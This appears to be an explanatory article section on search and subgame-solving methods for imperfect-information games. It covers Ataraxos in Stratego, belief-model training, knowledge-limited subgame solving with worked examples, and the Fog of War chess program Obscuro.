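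Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. The Ataraxos paper estimates that DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program that did not reach the level of the best humans, cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train.

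The method also works with more than two players when they form teams. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, two players cooperate against a third, and Ataraxos beat the best previous programs. In Hanabi, a fully cooperative game for two to five players, it set new records for every number of players. Teammates in both games have the same interests, so these results do not address the problem that Li and Huang raise.

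### Beliefs that follow a changing strategy

Ataraxos changes its strategy by only one small step per move, which limits how much search can improve it. Kubicek and colleagues instead keep training the strategy during the game, using either the re-solving gadget or the fixed target that limits how far the strategy can move from the blueprint. The belief model then has to be updated to match the changing strategy.

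The model is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It generates a sequence of actions, including random events, that could have led to the current situation, rather than guessing the hidden pieces directly. The same design therefore works for any game whose history can be written as a list of actions.

For unsafe solving, the model learns from ordinary self-play games. For the gadget, the training examples need different weights, because the gadget leaves out the opponent's reach probabilities. Suppose chance and the program's own play make two hidden states equally likely, but the opponent's strategy leads to the first with probability 0.5 and to the second with probability 0.1. Self-play then produces the first state five times as often. Training weights each example by one over the opponent's reach probability, here 2 and 10, so that the two states count equally.

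As the program solves again at each move, its strategy moves away from the one that produced the training games. If the belief model stayed the same, its beliefs would still be based on the old strategy. Poker programs handle this by multiplying their ranges by the new action probabilities, but a neural network doesn't store a list of probabilities to multiply. Kubicek and colleagues therefore keep training the belief model along with the strategy during play.

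The size of the game also constrained their choice of gadget. In the max-margin gadget, the opponent picks one hidden state out of all those she could be in, and in a large game nobody knows how many there are. In the re-solving gadget, she chooses only whether to enter or stay out, so a small network with two outputs can represent her choice.

In the Battleship matches described earlier, where solving during play won more than 80% of games, the single-step update used by Ataraxos gained very little. Kubicek and colleagues discard the changes to the network after each game, because the network uses the same parameters for every position, and improvements in one position spoiled play in others.

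They could check the belief model only in small games, where the true distribution can be computed. The version trained for the gadget was sometimes more accurate than the one trained for unsafe solving. They suggest this is because unsafe solving's probabilities are often close to zero and so harder to learn.

### Ignoring what the opponent cannot believe

A program can also shrink the subgame itself. In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Zhang and Sandholm proposed *knowledge-limited subgame solving*, which keeps only positions close to those the program considers possible. They explain it with a game in which chance picks a number n from 1 to 100. The program learns n/2 and the opponent learns (n + 1)/2, both rounded down. Both players then choose heads or tails.

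If the program is told 2, the number is 4 or 5. If it is 4, the opponent thinks it is 3 or 4. If it is 5, she thinks it is 5 or 6. So she may be considering any number from 3 to 6. If the number were 3, the program's clue would also allow 2, and so on. The chain eventually links all 100 numbers, so a full subgame would have to include them all.

Knowledge-limited solving stops after the first links. It looks for the program's best play with 4 and 5. It also keeps 3 and 6, because the opponent must act the same way whether the program has 3 or 4, and whether it has 5 or 6, but it fixes the program's play with 3 and 6 to match the blueprint. It drops all the other numbers.

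This can make a program much easier to exploit. Suppose only the program learns a number from 1 to 100, and the two players then play matching pennies for a dollar, which the opponent wins if the pennies match. The blueprint plays heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so an opponent can win 4 cents per game. When the number is 7, the program treats its play with the other 99 numbers as fixed. It then always plays tails with 7, because that brings its overall share of heads closer to half. It reasons the same way with every other number, so it ends up always playing tails, and an opponent who also plays tails wins a dollar per game. A program makes a similar error when it uses the same gift in two subgames.

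Zhang and Sandholm prove that three methods limit the damage. The program can save each solution and use it only in later games. It can solve only at some of its decisions, chosen so that the opponent never confuses positions from two of them. Or it can start from an exact equilibrium, and then no opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy can exploit the result.

In practice the problem rarely appeared. In tests with deliberately weakened blueprints for nine small games, including versions of poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, solving again at every decision lowered exploitability in all nine, for example from 0.181 to 0.125 in Liar's Dice, with payoffs between −1 and 1. Exploitability rose only in the number game, from 0.0013 to 0.0098.

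### Obscuro

A Fog of War chess program built on this method in 2021 lost 9 games out of 10 to the top-rated human player. Its search tree covered only a few moves, and as the game went on, the program ignored positions that it had never examined. Zhang and Sandholm point out that this amounts to assuming that the opponent knew the exact position a few moves earlier.

Their later program, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe what it does with the list on each move:

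1. It takes the search tree from its previous move and deletes every position that the opponent could not believe in, whichever of the possible positions is the real one.
2. It draws positions from the list at random, all equally likely, and adds them until it has a few hundred.
3. It solves the resulting game with a version of CFR while extending the tree, and takes the values of new positions from Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine.

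Obscuro makes two assumptions to compensate for the missing positions. It treats the positions it deleted as irrelevant, even though they could affect the correct move through a longer chain of beliefs. In one example, nine steps of "I think that you think" link two quite different positions after two moves each. For each newly added position, Obscuro assumes that the opponent knows exactly where every piece is. This pessimistic assumption applies only to the added positions. In the part of the tree carried over from earlier moves, the opponent remains uncertain, so Obscuro can still bluff.

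Unlike the 2021 method, Obscuro also recomputes its own play at positions that only the opponent considers possible, and it scored 58% against a version that kept that play fixed. When it uses the re-solving gadget, it also gives the solver a prior over the opponent's possible situations. Half the weight comes from her strategy in the previous search, and the other half is uniform. Over 10,000 games, this prior scored 53.3% against a purely uniform one.

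Obscuro has no safety guarantee. It also has no blueprint for the whole game, only its solution from the previous move, so Zhang and Sandholm consider it unclear what comparing exploitability would mean. Still, it scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program, won 97 of 100 games against human players of varying strength, and beat the top-ranked player 16–4 in August 2024 on ordinary consumer hardware.

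Each of the two programs lacks something the other has. Zhang and Sandholm suggest drawing positions from a model of how the opponent plays, as Ataraxos's belief network does, instead of treating them all as equally likely. Sokota and colleagues suggest adding ideas from knowledge-limited solving to Ataraxos, so that its search could keep improving with more computing time instead of stopping after one step.
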